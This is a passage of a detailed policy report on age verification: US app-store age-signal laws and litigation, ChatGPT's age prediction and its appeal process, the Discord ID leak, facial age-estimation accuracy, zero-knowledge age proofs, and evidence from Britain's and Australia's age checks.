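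The system relies on self-declaration, usually by a parent. The law relies on an adult to set up a child's device, but it doesn't require the operating system's maker to check. A teenager who sets up her own phone can enter an earlier birth year and pass as an adult in every app that uses the signal. A developer must disregard the signal only if the developer already has "clear and convincing" information that she is a different age.

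A developer that receives the age signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. This narrows a gap in California's SB 243, which protects minors only when a chatbot operator knows they are minors. From January, operators will get that information from the user's phone, at least for children whose parents entered the right birth date. Developers that break the age-signal law face penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $7,500 for intentional ones.

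### What happens in a browser

In Texas, the teenager can avoid the process by opening the chatbot's website. SB 2420 applies only to app stores and to developers who distribute apps through them, so the website receives no age range and her parent receives no consent request.

Utah's amendments extend its law to apps that come with the phone, including browsers. When a user first opens one of these apps, its developer must request either the user's age category or a parent's consent. The law does not require browsers to pass this information on to the websites the user visits.

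In California, if she uses the same account on the chatbot's website as in the app, the company must treat her as a 13- to 15-year-old there too. If the website lets her use the chatbot without signing in, the company receives no signal and can treat her like any other visitor.

California legislators considered closing that gap with an earlier version of AB 1856, which would have made browsers and websites request users' age ranges. EFF opposed the requirement as a threat to speech, privacy and security (*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, 2026), but withdrew its opposition after a Senate committee struck it (EFF, 2026). Legislators had removed a similar provision from AB 1043 the year before, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *California AB 1043*. Californians, including minors, can therefore still read a website or use a chatbot on one without sending it their age range.

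| | Texas SB 2420 | Utah SB 142, as amended | California AB 1043, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the age range | The app store verifies it | The app store verifies it, and a parent attests to a minor's age | The person setting up the device enters it |
| Parent's consent to downloads | For each one | Required | Not required |
| Chatbot opened in a browser | Not covered | The browser's developer may learn the user's age range, but the chatbot's website does not | Covered if the user signs in to the same account |
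| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | Only minors and their parents | The attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force during an appeal | Duties begin May 6, 2027 | Duties begin January 1, 2027 |

Alabama and Louisiana also have laws like those in Utah and Texas. Alabama's takes effect on January 1, 2027 and Louisiana's on July 1, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026).

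### How the Texas law survived in court

A student group and CCIA, the trade association that also challenged Florida's social media law, sued to stop SB 2420. Judge Robert Pitman applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law in December 2025, just before it was due to take effect. He compared it to requiring "every bookstore to verify the age of every customer at the door" and to get a parent's permission before a teenager could go in or buy a book (quoted in *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law*).

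The Fifth Circuit suspended his order on May 28, 2026 and explained why a week later, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). Its main reason was that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction. The judges wrote that this is true even of a free app, because users provide their personal data in exchange. Commercial speech gets at most intermediate scrutiny, so Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between the rules and its interest in protecting children, and the judges thought it probably had one. They also thought the law might not regulate speech at all.

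The judges also disagreed with Pitman about the exemptions for emergency and college testing apps. He had read them as defining what the whole law covers, but the exemptions apply only to parental consent, and the judges thought a court could strike one out and leave the rest. They criticised him for not comparing the law's unconstitutional uses with its legitimate ones. The challenge to Georgia's social media law had failed for lack of the same comparison. They also said his order should not have stopped Texas from enforcing the law against companies that hadn't sued.

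On July 6, the Supreme Court refused to restore the injunction without giving reasons (*Order List*, 2026). The appeal still appears to be undecided, and the Fifth Circuit has only predicted the outcome. One of its three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed to suspend the injunction but did not join the reasoning.

One objection to that reasoning is that, although a listing for a newspaper's app may be an advertisement, a teenager whose parent says no also loses access to the newspaper through the app. The California law in *Brown* also regulated a commercial transaction, the sale of video games, and the Supreme Court still applied strict scrutiny. Texas can answer that California singled out violent games, while SB 2420 treats nearly all apps alike.

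Florida could not simply use the commercial argument to defend the Safe Screens Act's app store duties, because the Eleventh Circuit rejected the state's similar argument about contracts in the HB 3 case. The state would do better to argue that a rule covering every app is content-neutral, as it successfully argued about HB 3.

No court has ruled on the merits of Utah's law. CCIA sued in February 2026, arguing that it raised many of the same problems as Texas's. Legislators then removed the state's power to enforce the law. Utah's attorney general told the court that officials "do not have the authority, and will not seek, to enforce the Act", according to MediaPost's *Utah AG Won't Enforce Law Restricting App Downloads*. CCIA dropped the case because it had no state enforcer left to sue.

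From May 2027, families can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can sue only if a company does something the law prohibits, such as enforcing terms of service against a minor without a parent's consent. Failing to check someone's age is not one of the prohibited acts, but a store that skipped the check would still take a risk, because it wouldn't know which users it could enforce its terms against.

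### Who wants the phone to do the checking

Meta has supported laws like Utah's. It would receive an age range that another company had paid to determine, and both Utah and Texas protect developers who rely on that information in good faith. Pornhub's owner also wants devices to determine users' ages, for much the same reason. The benefit to Meta is smaller in Texas because SB 2420 does not exempt social media platforms from age checks that other laws require.

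Smaller app makers have less to gain. Many have no legal reason to know their users' ages, yet they must rate their apps, report changes and build a system to receive the age signals. In *Brief for Software & Information Industry Association, TechNet, and Engine Advocacy* (2026), three technology trade groups asked the Supreme Court to block the Texas law again.

The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Won't Block Texas App Store Age Verification Law* notes that Apple and Google belong to CCIA. Apple objects that the Texas law makes it collect sensitive information. In *Introducing Play Age Signals API (beta)*, Google told developers that it had "user privacy and trust concerns". Both companies would also bear the cost of checking ages and the liability for doing it badly. Google prefers California's design, as Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025)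 shows. There, Google has to ask for a birth date and pass on an age range, and it is not liable for a wrong signal if it acts in good faith.

Supporters among parents and child safety groups want one place where a parent can say no. Educate and Empower Kids welcomes the signals in *Apple and Google's Age Signals are a HUGE Win*, and a coalition of child advocacy groups (2026) filed a Supreme Court brief supporting Texas. Todd Weiler, who sponsored Utah's law, told Deseret News (2026) that other businesses already respect the principle that minors can't make contracts. That principle is a reason to have a parent approve a chatbot's terms of service, but not a reason for Texas to forbid the parent to approve several apps at once.

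Groups with different political views oppose these laws. EFF still objects to AB 1043, and *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (Alajaji, 2026) describes the provisions that legislators removed as a threat to people who only want to browse the internet. Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Keeps Texas App Store Law Alive* opposes SB 2420 on both limited-government and privacy grounds. ITIF, whose analyst Ambrose criticised age verification for chatbots, argues in its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) that Texas has "deputized" app stores as gatekeepers to protected speech.

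### Is one check per device more private?

The privacy argument for checking age on the phone is that fewer companies see the user's proof of age. An adult who uses five age-restricted services may have to send a licence to five verification providers, any of which could lose it. With an app store check, one company sees the licence or card, and the five services receive only an age range. That company often has the customer's payment details already. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* presents the California law as part of a move away from checks on individual sites, after a breach at Discord exposed the risks.

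But this saves checks only if the store's check replaces the others, and in Texas it mostly doesn't. People reach pornography sites through a browser, so those sites must still verify every visitor under HB 1181. A law like Texas's also adds a check for adults who use no restricted services, because they must prove their age to open a new app store account even if they only want Wikipedia or a weather forecast.

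It also gives age information to companies that don't need it. Google has objected that a weather app shouldn't need to know how old its users are. An age range reveals much less than a licence, but it identifies children to every developer whose app they install, including any who would misuse the information. A developer whose app requests the signal regularly, as California allows, could also work out a user's birthday from the day they move from one range to the next. Both states restrict what developers may do with the signal, but a regulator would have trouble checking whether thousands of small companies comply.

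The California design is arguably more private, because nobody has to show a document and an adult reveals only an unverified age or birth date to a company that often knows it already. It is also much easier to get around, because a 15-year-old can make up a date. That may be acceptable when the signal only turns on break reminders and content limits, since a teenager loses little by being honest. A state that wanted to bar minors from a chatbot completely, as Florida has asked a judge to do with ChatGPT, would need something closer to the Texas check, plus a separate check for the website.

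## ChatGPT's age prediction and the Discord leak: accuracy and privacy

Age signals from phones miss many people who use ChatGPT in a browser. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced its own system, which guesses users' ages from how they use their accounts. An adult mistaken for a minor can appeal by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. The chat platform Discord also let users appeal with an ID, and in 2025 hackers accessed the ID images of about 70,000 of them.

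### What the system reads and what it changes

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the system uses: how long an account has existed, what times of day its owner is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user stated. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs these signals. Someone who asks about eighth-grade algebra every weekday afternoon could be a pupil, a parent or a tutor.

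If the age prediction is uncertain or the system has too little information, OpenAI applies the restricted version. The prediction can change later, so an adult may lose the full version after using it for months. The account stays open, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed accounts it judges to belong to minors in ChatGPT for Teens. This version reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also adds break reminders and a feature that steers teenagers away from copying homework answers (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It shows no advertisements. A parent who has linked an account can change some settings but can't read the conversations.

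An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor loses much less than they would under Florida's proposed ban, though a novelist might lose help with a violent scene.

### How an adult appeals

Persona, which Character.AI also used for its age checks, handles the appeals. Depending on the country, it asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If the user sends an ID, Persona checks the birth date and compares the photo with the selfie. Users may cover the document's number, but their name, birth date and photo must be visible.

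According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check. OpenAI receives a birth date or an estimated age, but never the images. It stores the date or age under its general privacy policy, with no stated deadline for deletion.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has verified the user. An adult who doesn't want their behaviour analysed can therefore end it by letting Persona check their face or ID. The other option is to email OpenAI an objection.

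In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to its current help page, only adults who lost the full version after an updated prediction can verify at any time. For everyone else, availability varies by account, so an adult whose account ChatGPT has treated as a teenager's from the start might not have the option. Because of a fault in the mobile app, some people have also seen a "Verify age" button that they can't use.

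### What is known about its errors

OpenAI published no error rates when it launched the system, and says on its help page only that the predictions are "not perfect". The only available figure, from a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, is that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version.

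The figure mattered because OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults. In early March it postponed that feature indefinitely, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems. The 12% figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the current rate could be quite different.

A later test suggests that the system can be slow to identify teenagers. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes the test, run by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts, with mentions of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark about how 13-year-olds develop, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

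This isn't an error rate, because the 1,000 prompts came from a much smaller, unstated number of accounts. The system also relies on patterns over time, so a week may be too short for it to predict a user's age. But a child who gives a false birth date would spend at least that week without the protections. A plain statement of age should also be easier to act on than a pattern of activity.

Adults have complained about the opposite mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system put some of them in teen mode and they saw the appeal process as an invasion of privacy. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many adults this has happened to.

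The signals OpenAI lists belong to accounts, so people who use ChatGPT without signing in provide hardly any of them. Torney and Radesky ask in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects signed-out teenagers, and OpenAI has published no answer. Florida's claim that the free version lacks age checks is strongest for signed-out users.

### Why a fairly accurate system flags so many adults

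An invented example shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. The system correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. (These numbers are illustrative and do not describe ChatGPT.)

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
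| All users | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies 95% of adults correctly, but adults outnumber minors nine to one, so the adults it misclassifies make up a third of flagged users (45,000 of 135,000). If only 5% of users were minors and the error rates stayed the same, the system would flag more adults (47,500) than minors (45,000).

Suppose a stricter setting catches 98% of the minors but also flags 15% of the adults. It would miss 2,000 minors instead of 10,000, but flag 135,000 adults instead of 45,000.

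Even so, prediction can greatly reduce the number of documents people have to send. In the original example, at most 45,000 adults need to appeal, whereas up to 900,000 would have to provide proof if the operator demanded it from everyone who wanted the full version. However, prediction requires the operator to analyse the behaviour of all one million users.

### How accurate face estimation is

When an adult appeals with a selfie, the result depends on a second age estimate, this one based on their face. The best public tests of facial age estimation come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Persona was not among the developers in NIST's August 2025 results, at least under its own name. No comparable public test exists for age predictions based on behaviour.

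The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, which NIST (2026) defines as the average difference between estimated and actual age, regardless of direction. If software estimates that a 17-year-old is 20 and an 18-year-old is 17, the errors are three years and one year, for an average of two. At an age gate with a limit of 18, the first error lets a minor in and the second keeps an adult out, but the average doesn't distinguish between them. So NIST also measures how many people of each age the software places at or above a chosen limit.

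*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's tests of programs that estimate age from photographs. The results have been updated repeatedly and covered 33 programs by August 2025. On immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best program to 5.9 years for the worst.

With errors of that size, a website that used 18 as the limit would let in many 17-year-olds. Operators can instead add a margin, as in a policy called Challenge 25, where the software lets in anyone who appears to be 25 or over and asks everyone else for more proof, as some shops do for alcohol. The table shows how often two of the programs estimated that people were 25 or over.

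| Actual age | Regula | Yoti (newest version tested) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% |

If the legal age is 18, the first three rows show minors who get in by mistake. These mistakes are more common near the cut-off because a smaller error is enough to cause one. A 14-year-old gets past Challenge 25 only if the software overestimates their age by about 11 years, while for a 17-year-old about eight is enough. Faces also change gradually, so someone just under 18 looks much like someone just over it.

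The last two rows show the effect on young adults. With Regula's program, 96% of 18-year-olds would have to give more proof, and with Yoti's, about 91% would. An operator that raised the limit to 28 and used Regula's program would cut the share of 17-year-olds who get in from 2.4% to 0.5%. But the share of all adults who have to give more proof would rise from 12.6% to 19%, assuming equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 71.

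Accuracy also depends on how the photograph is taken. Jumio's program placed 8.8% of girls aged 14 to 17 at 25 or over in the office photographs, but 42.9% in pictures that border officers took with a webcam. A selfie taken in a bedroom may be more like the webcam pictures. Hanaoka and colleagues also found that estimates for one person changed during a one-minute video as he talked, smiled or took off his glasses. They did not test repeated attempts or disguises, both of which a determined teenager could try.

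### Differences by sex, birthplace and skin tone

In 30 of the 33 programs, girls aged 14 to 17 were more likely than boys to pass as 25 or over. For Yoti's newest version, the rates were 5.6% for girls and 0.8% for boys. Age gates that use such software will wrongly admit more underage girls than boys, even if the software's average error looks acceptable.

Results also vary by country of birth, which NIST groups into six regions. One program from Innovatrics placed 22% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa at 25 or over, compared with 2% of the girls and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. But a program from Dermalog made this mistake most often with girls from Eastern Europe. NIST concluded in 2024 that no program stood out, since one that does well on some groups can do badly on others.

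NIST does not report results by skin tone. The Fitzpatrick scale, which is commonly used to classify skin tone, was designed to describe how easily skin burns in the sun, and skin colour in a photograph depends heavily on the lighting and the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues add that software may respond to many other features, such as cheekbones or eyebrows. They use birthplace as a rough substitute for ethnicity and leave out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, including the United States. A Florida judge therefore can't use the regional results to determine how often the software would get the ages of Black teenagers born in Florida wrong.

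Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest age-estimation programs had lower average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups in the May 2026 results. Innovatrics had reduced its average error for people born in East Africa to under three and a half years. That is still far too large to separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so an 18-year-old whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor may need to show an ID.

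### How the Discord leak happened

Discord disclosed its leak on October 3, 2025. An intruder had accessed its customer support system through an outside company that answered users' requests. The support records included names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to staff and, in some cases, the last four digits of a payment card. They also included photographs of driving licences and passports. Discord said about 70,000 users might have had their ID photographs exposed.

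The hackers claimed to have more than two million such images and demanded a ransom. Discord said their numbers were false and refused to pay. It named the contractor as 5CA, which denied that anyone had broken into its own systems and said human error might have caused the leak.

This collection came from users who disputed the result of Discord's ordinary age check and appealed by sending ID photographs to the support team. The ordinary check used face scans that, according to Discord, stayed on the user's device, or IDs that went to a specialist company for prompt deletion. The photographs sent in appeals became attachments to support tickets, which companies normally keep so that staff can look up earlier complaints. Discord did not explain in its announcement how long it had kept the images or why it still needed them.

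The people most exposed were therefore adults whom the first check had misjudged, and anyone else who had disputed their age group. The appeals process matters as much for privacy as the main check. In the earlier example, an intruder would look for the documents of the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults.

Discord cut off the contractor's access, informed the police and emailed the affected users, some of whom sued. Users can't change their face or birth date the way they can a stolen password, and replacing a passport takes time and money.

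The leak also made users less willing to accept new checks. In February 2026, Discord announced that it would treat every account worldwide as a teenager's unless it had reason to believe the owner was an adult. After an angry response, it postponed the plan to the second half of the year and promised more ways to verify age. It also ended a short trial in Britain with Persona, the company that handles OpenAI's appeals.

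### Deleting images and separating the companies

The simplest protection is to delete each image as soon as someone has checked it. If 45,000 adults appealed over a year at a steady rate, a company that kept every image would hold 45,000 by the end of the year, while one that deleted them after seven days would never hold more than about 900. An intruder could still copy new images for as long as they had access. Users also cannot confirm that a company has deleted anything, so a promise to delete images is worth little without outside inspections.

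A second protection is to keep the company that sees the ID from learning which site the user wants to enter. France requires pornography sites to offer a check of this kind, known as double anonymity. The user proves their age to a verification company, which issues a digital token confirming that they are over 18. The user's own browser or app then passes the token to the website without revealing the user's name.

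This works only if the two companies can't later match their records of the token. If the token contains a serial number, the verification company could record who received it, then identify the visitor if the website shared the numbers it had collected. A blind signature prevents this by letting the verification company sign a token without seeing its number.

OpenAI's arrangement with Persona offers less separation, because Persona knows that the person is verifying their age for ChatGPT.

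### A zero-knowledge proof, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because the user doesn't have to send an ID to anyone at the time of the check. Matteo Frigo and Abhi Shelat developed a version for digital driving licences in *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA* (2024), and Google released code based on their work in July 2025. A check for an adult who wants to use a chatbot would go like this:

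1. A state licensing agency issues a digital licence to the adult's phone. The licence contains their name, birth date, expiry date and a public key that belongs to the phone. The matching private key stays locked in the phone's security chip. The agency signs the whole licence with its own private key.
2. The chatbot's website asks whether the user is over 18 and sends a random number that it has never used before.
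3. The adult unlocks the phone and agrees. The security chip signs the random number, so nobody can record this answer and reuse it later.
4. The phone calculates a proof that four things are true: the agency's signature on the licence is valid, the birth date is at least 18 years ago, the licence hasn't expired, and the phone named in the licence signed the website's random number.
5. The website checks the proof using the agency's public key, which anyone can look up. It learns that some holder of a valid licence from that agency is over 18. It doesn't receive the name, the birth date, the licence or either signature.

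Digital licences can already show a website a single line, such as "over 18", and withhold the rest. Hiding the agency's signature is also important because it is a number unique to each licence. Two websites that received the same signature would know they had the same visitor, and the agency could tell them who it was.

In the fourth step, the website has to rely on a calculation on data it can't see. The phone writes out every stage of the calculation, disguises the values with random numbers, and spreads them over a long table with a lot of built-in repetition. It sends the website a short digital fingerprint of the table, after which it can't change any entry without being caught. It must then reveal a random selection of entries. These are too few and too well disguised to reveal anything about the licence.

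Because of the repetition, one false statement, such as a wrong birth date, would spoil a large part of the table. If it spoils at least a quarter of the entries and the phone must reveal 100 at random, the chance that all 100 miss the spoiled part is at most about 0.75 to the power of 100, or roughly three in ten trillion. Frigo and Shelat reported that a phone could produce the complete proof in about 1.2 seconds.

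A proof like this could also serve as the anonymous option under New York's chatbot law.

### What the proof leaves unsolved

Adults who have no suitable ID can't use the proof. University of Maryland researchers estimated in 2024 that almost 21 million American citizens of voting age, about 9%, had no current driving licence, and that about 2.6 million had no government photo ID. Young adults were among those most likely to lack a licence, and they are also the adults most likely to need a document check after face estimation. Many people with a licence live in a state that doesn't issue a digital version, or own a phone that can't store one.

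A child who borrows a parent's phone and knows the passcode may also be able to pass the check, because the proof shows only that an adult's licence is on the phone, not who is holding it. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan for each proof would help, unless the parent unlocks the phone and hands it over.

Anonymity also makes some cheating harder to catch. An adult could set up a service that answers age requests for hundreds of teenagers, and websites couldn't tell that all the proofs came from one licence. Limiting how often each licence can be used would make this harder, but the system would then need to count uses without identifying the user.

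The method also depends on the issuer. If the licensing agency records a birth date wrongly, suspends a licence or has a technical failure, an adult could lose access to every service that accepts only that agency's licences. Having several issuers, such as banks, the passport office and state agencies, would reduce this risk, but each website would have to decide which to trust. In practice, people would also depend on Apple and Google, whose software stores the licences on most phones.

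### Why chatbot conversations need more protection

Linking a person's identity to their chatbot records exposes much more than linking it to a pornography site's record of the videos they watched. Chatbot records can contain the person's symptoms, debts, doubts about a marriage and complaints about an employer, in their own words and often over several years.

Other people can also obtain the record. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A company can also sell its records, as the Character.AI bankruptcy shows.

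An age check matters most to someone who uses a free account with no name attached, or no account at all, to ask ChatGPT about an abusive partner or an illness they haven't told anyone about. If they have to send Persona an ID, a second company knows for a time that they use ChatGPT, and OpenAI may receive their exact birth date. The check changes little for an adult who already pays for ChatGPT with a credit card under their real name.

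A zero-knowledge proof would avoid creating that new link, but it would not remove identifying details from the conversations. A user who mentions their street, workplace and children's names has identified themselves without showing any document. Protecting that user also requires limits on how long the operator keeps conversations and who may read them.

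## Britain and Australia: what happened when age checks took effect

Britain and Australia provide evidence of how people respond to nationwide age checks, which tests of how often software misjudges a face don't measure. Britain has enforced checks for pornography and some other harmful material since July 25, 2025. Australia has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts since December 10, 2025.

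Regulators in both countries have published figures from before and after these dates. The figures measure two things, which *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, calls outputs and outcomes. Outputs are the direct results of carrying out a policy, such as closed accounts. Outcomes are the changes that follow, such as children spending less time on social media or encountering less harm. A policy can lead to millions of age checks without changing outcomes much.

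### What Britain requires

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography sites to use "highly effective" age assurance. The duty began in January 2025 for sites that publish their own material and in July 2025 for services where users post it. Other services that host users' posts have the same duty only if their rules allow pornography or content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

*Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, covers roughly the first six months of enforcement. Ofcom lists seven methods that can be highly effective, including facial age estimation, photo ID and credit card checks, but self-declaration doesn't qualify.

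Age prediction is not on the list either, because Ofcom doubts that it works well enough. Four social media services in Ofcom's sample used it as their first check, and some may have missed large numbers of children. Ofcom wants services that use it to show reliable evidence that their systems work, or to add another method. OpenAI uses the same kind of system for ChatGPT.

### Checks, traffic and fines

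Users completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. This total measures how much the checks were used, not what effect they had. The services accepted as adults an average of 57.8% of the people who completed a check. The rest included children, but also adults who looked too young and had to try another method, so the figure doesn't show how many minors the checks stopped.

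By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages, ten blocked British users, and 26 did neither. In a larger group of sites that Ofcom examined, a quarter or fewer of the less visited ones had checks.

Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Ofcom also followed 58 pornography sites that either kept their checks throughout or never had any. Visits to the sites with checks fell sharply. Visits to the 17 sites without checks were broadly stable overall, but ten of those sites gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. The American search study had found a similar shift toward sites that ignored the law.

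A site that adds age checks can lose visitors to competitors that don't, and that loss costs it more than the checks do, especially if it depends on advertising. The price of the checks doesn't explain why so many sites avoid them, since the companies in Ofcom's sample typically paid about six pence per check, far less than the 40 cents or more per visitor that the trial court estimated in the Texas case.

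Ofcom has tried to remove that advantage through enforcement. By July 2026, it had opened 23 investigations into the companies behind 88 adult services, and 73% of those services had added checks or blocked British users. It had also fined seven companies a total of £4.38 million, and the largest fine was £1.35 million. But Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography services, so it can investigate only a small fraction of them.

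### VPN use

About 2.2 million people a day now use VPN apps in Britain, compared with 1.2 million before July 25, 2025. An earlier Ofcom estimate, quoted in research published by the UK government, was that use temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million. Ofcom has since changed its data supplier, and the newer figures show a lasting increase.

These figures don't include users' ages or their reasons for using a VPN. In a March 2026 survey of children aged 11 to 17, a quarter had used one in the previous six months, but only 5% had done so to reach content or features meant for older people. Some children may not have admitted it.

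Privacy concerns give adults a reason to use VPNs. In an Ofcom survey of people who had stopped watching online pornography because they were worried about proving their age, 76% said they did not want to share personal information with such sites. VPN use makes the fall in visits look larger than it was, because Ofcom's traffic data miss anyone who connected to a VPN before opening a site.

### What British children saw

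The most direct evidence on pornography comes from software that tracked the devices of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026. In a typical month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and the other half visited at least one site where they could probably see pornography. Eighty-seven percent of visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left.

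Only five children visited pornography sites both in this round of the study and in an earlier round, before the checks took effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but five children are too few to represent the country, and some of them went to other sites. One 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub in the first round visited 25 different sites in the second.

Search engines make this easier. When Ofcom searched for general pornographic terms without signing in, a third of the first-page results on Google and more than half of those on Bing led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users.

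The results for other harmful content are less encouraging:

| Measure | Before July 2025 | November or December 2025 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11 to 17 who recalled seeing any listed type of harmful content in the past four weeks | 70% | 73% | Outcome |
| Children aged 11 to 17 who recalled something inappropriate online that upset or scared them | 29% | 24% | Outcome |
| Internet users aged 15 to 17 who visited at least one of the three most used dating apps in a month | 12% | 12% | Outcome |

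The first two rows show different trends, perhaps because children saw as much harmful material as before but less of the most upsetting kind. Age checks are also only part of the protection. Even after an age check identifies a user as 13, a platform can still recommend a harmful post to them if it hasn't recognised the post as harmful. Ofcom does not claim that the Act caused either change.

### Lawful material behind the gate

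Some companies restricted more than pornography. In the first week of enforcement, BBC journalists found that X and Reddit had limited access to some posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Hiding too much from adults is less risky for a platform than showing too much to children, which can bring a penalty, so platforms have an incentive to be cautious.

Adults also lost access to legal pornography. Pornhub introduced age checks in July 2025 but stopped accepting new users in Britain on February 2, 2026, so an adult without an account could no longer get in, even by proving their age.

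Nobody knows how many adults the checks have wrongly excluded. Many of the 32 services Ofcom examined had no full appeals process, and only six could say how many appeals had succeeded.

### Australia's ban on accounts

The Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. Unlike Florida's social media law, HB 3, it makes no exception for parental consent. Children and parents face no penalties, but platforms can be fined up to A$109.2 million. In eSafety's view, the law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and Reddit. The law doesn't forbid children from watching videos or reading posts without an account.

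Platforms restricted access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Meta (2026) counted more than 750,000 removals on Facebook and Instagram by the end of June. The company's total had reached 1.5 million by November 30, according to The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026).

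These totals are for accounts, so they don't show how many children lost access. One teenager may have had accounts on five platforms, and if she opens a new one after each closure, the number of removals rises while she keeps using the platforms.

### How many children kept their accounts

eSafety's evaluation avoids that problem by asking the same children about their accounts before and after the ban. It covers 803 children aged 10 to 15, surveyed in November or December 2025 and again in March or April 2026.

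| Measure | Before the ban | Three months after | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform that they had used in the past four weeks | 52.4% | 42.1% | Output |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% | Outcome |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% | Outcome |
| Thought children their age without social media were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% | Outcome |
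| Had used social media without their parent being aware of it (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% | Unintended outcome |

About 37% of all the children had an account both times, or roughly seven in ten of those who started with one. Cyber Daily reported that parents gave a similar figure in an earlier survey. The share of children who still used the platforms, 81.5%, is a poor measure of whether companies obeyed the law, because it includes those who watched YouTube without signing in.

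Independent studies also found limited change. University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

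A later study suggests that access remained common after the first few months. In July 2026, researchers surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15, and 105 of them (77%) had kept or created at least one account since the ban began. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that their daily use was similar to that of a different group of teenagers surveyed in February 2024. Because the groups were different and the sample was small, the comparison could miss a modest change.

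### How they got past the check

Many didn't have to get past anything. Half of the children in eSafety's survey who still had an account (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. They could choose more than one reason, and the others included the following:

- The account listed their age as 16 or over (37.1%).
- The platform's check got their age wrong (18.2%).
- They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID (12%).
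- A parent helped them (10.9%).
- They used a VPN (7.4%).

*Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from the evaluation's academic partner, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, treats the 50.2% as the most important number because it concerns what platforms did rather than what children did. VPN use may have been low only because few children needed a VPN, and it could rise if platforms start to check everyone.

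*Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), eSafety's March compliance update, found that some platforms also let children repeat the same age check until it classed them as 16 or over. If a face scan wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt were independent, she would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Repeated scans of one face are not fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but unlimited attempts still undermine an otherwise reasonable check.

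It is harder to stop minors from using someone else's ID. One 15-year-old told the news agency AAP that she had regained her Instagram account by scanning her mother's ID, which put her age at 53.

### Effects on wellbeing

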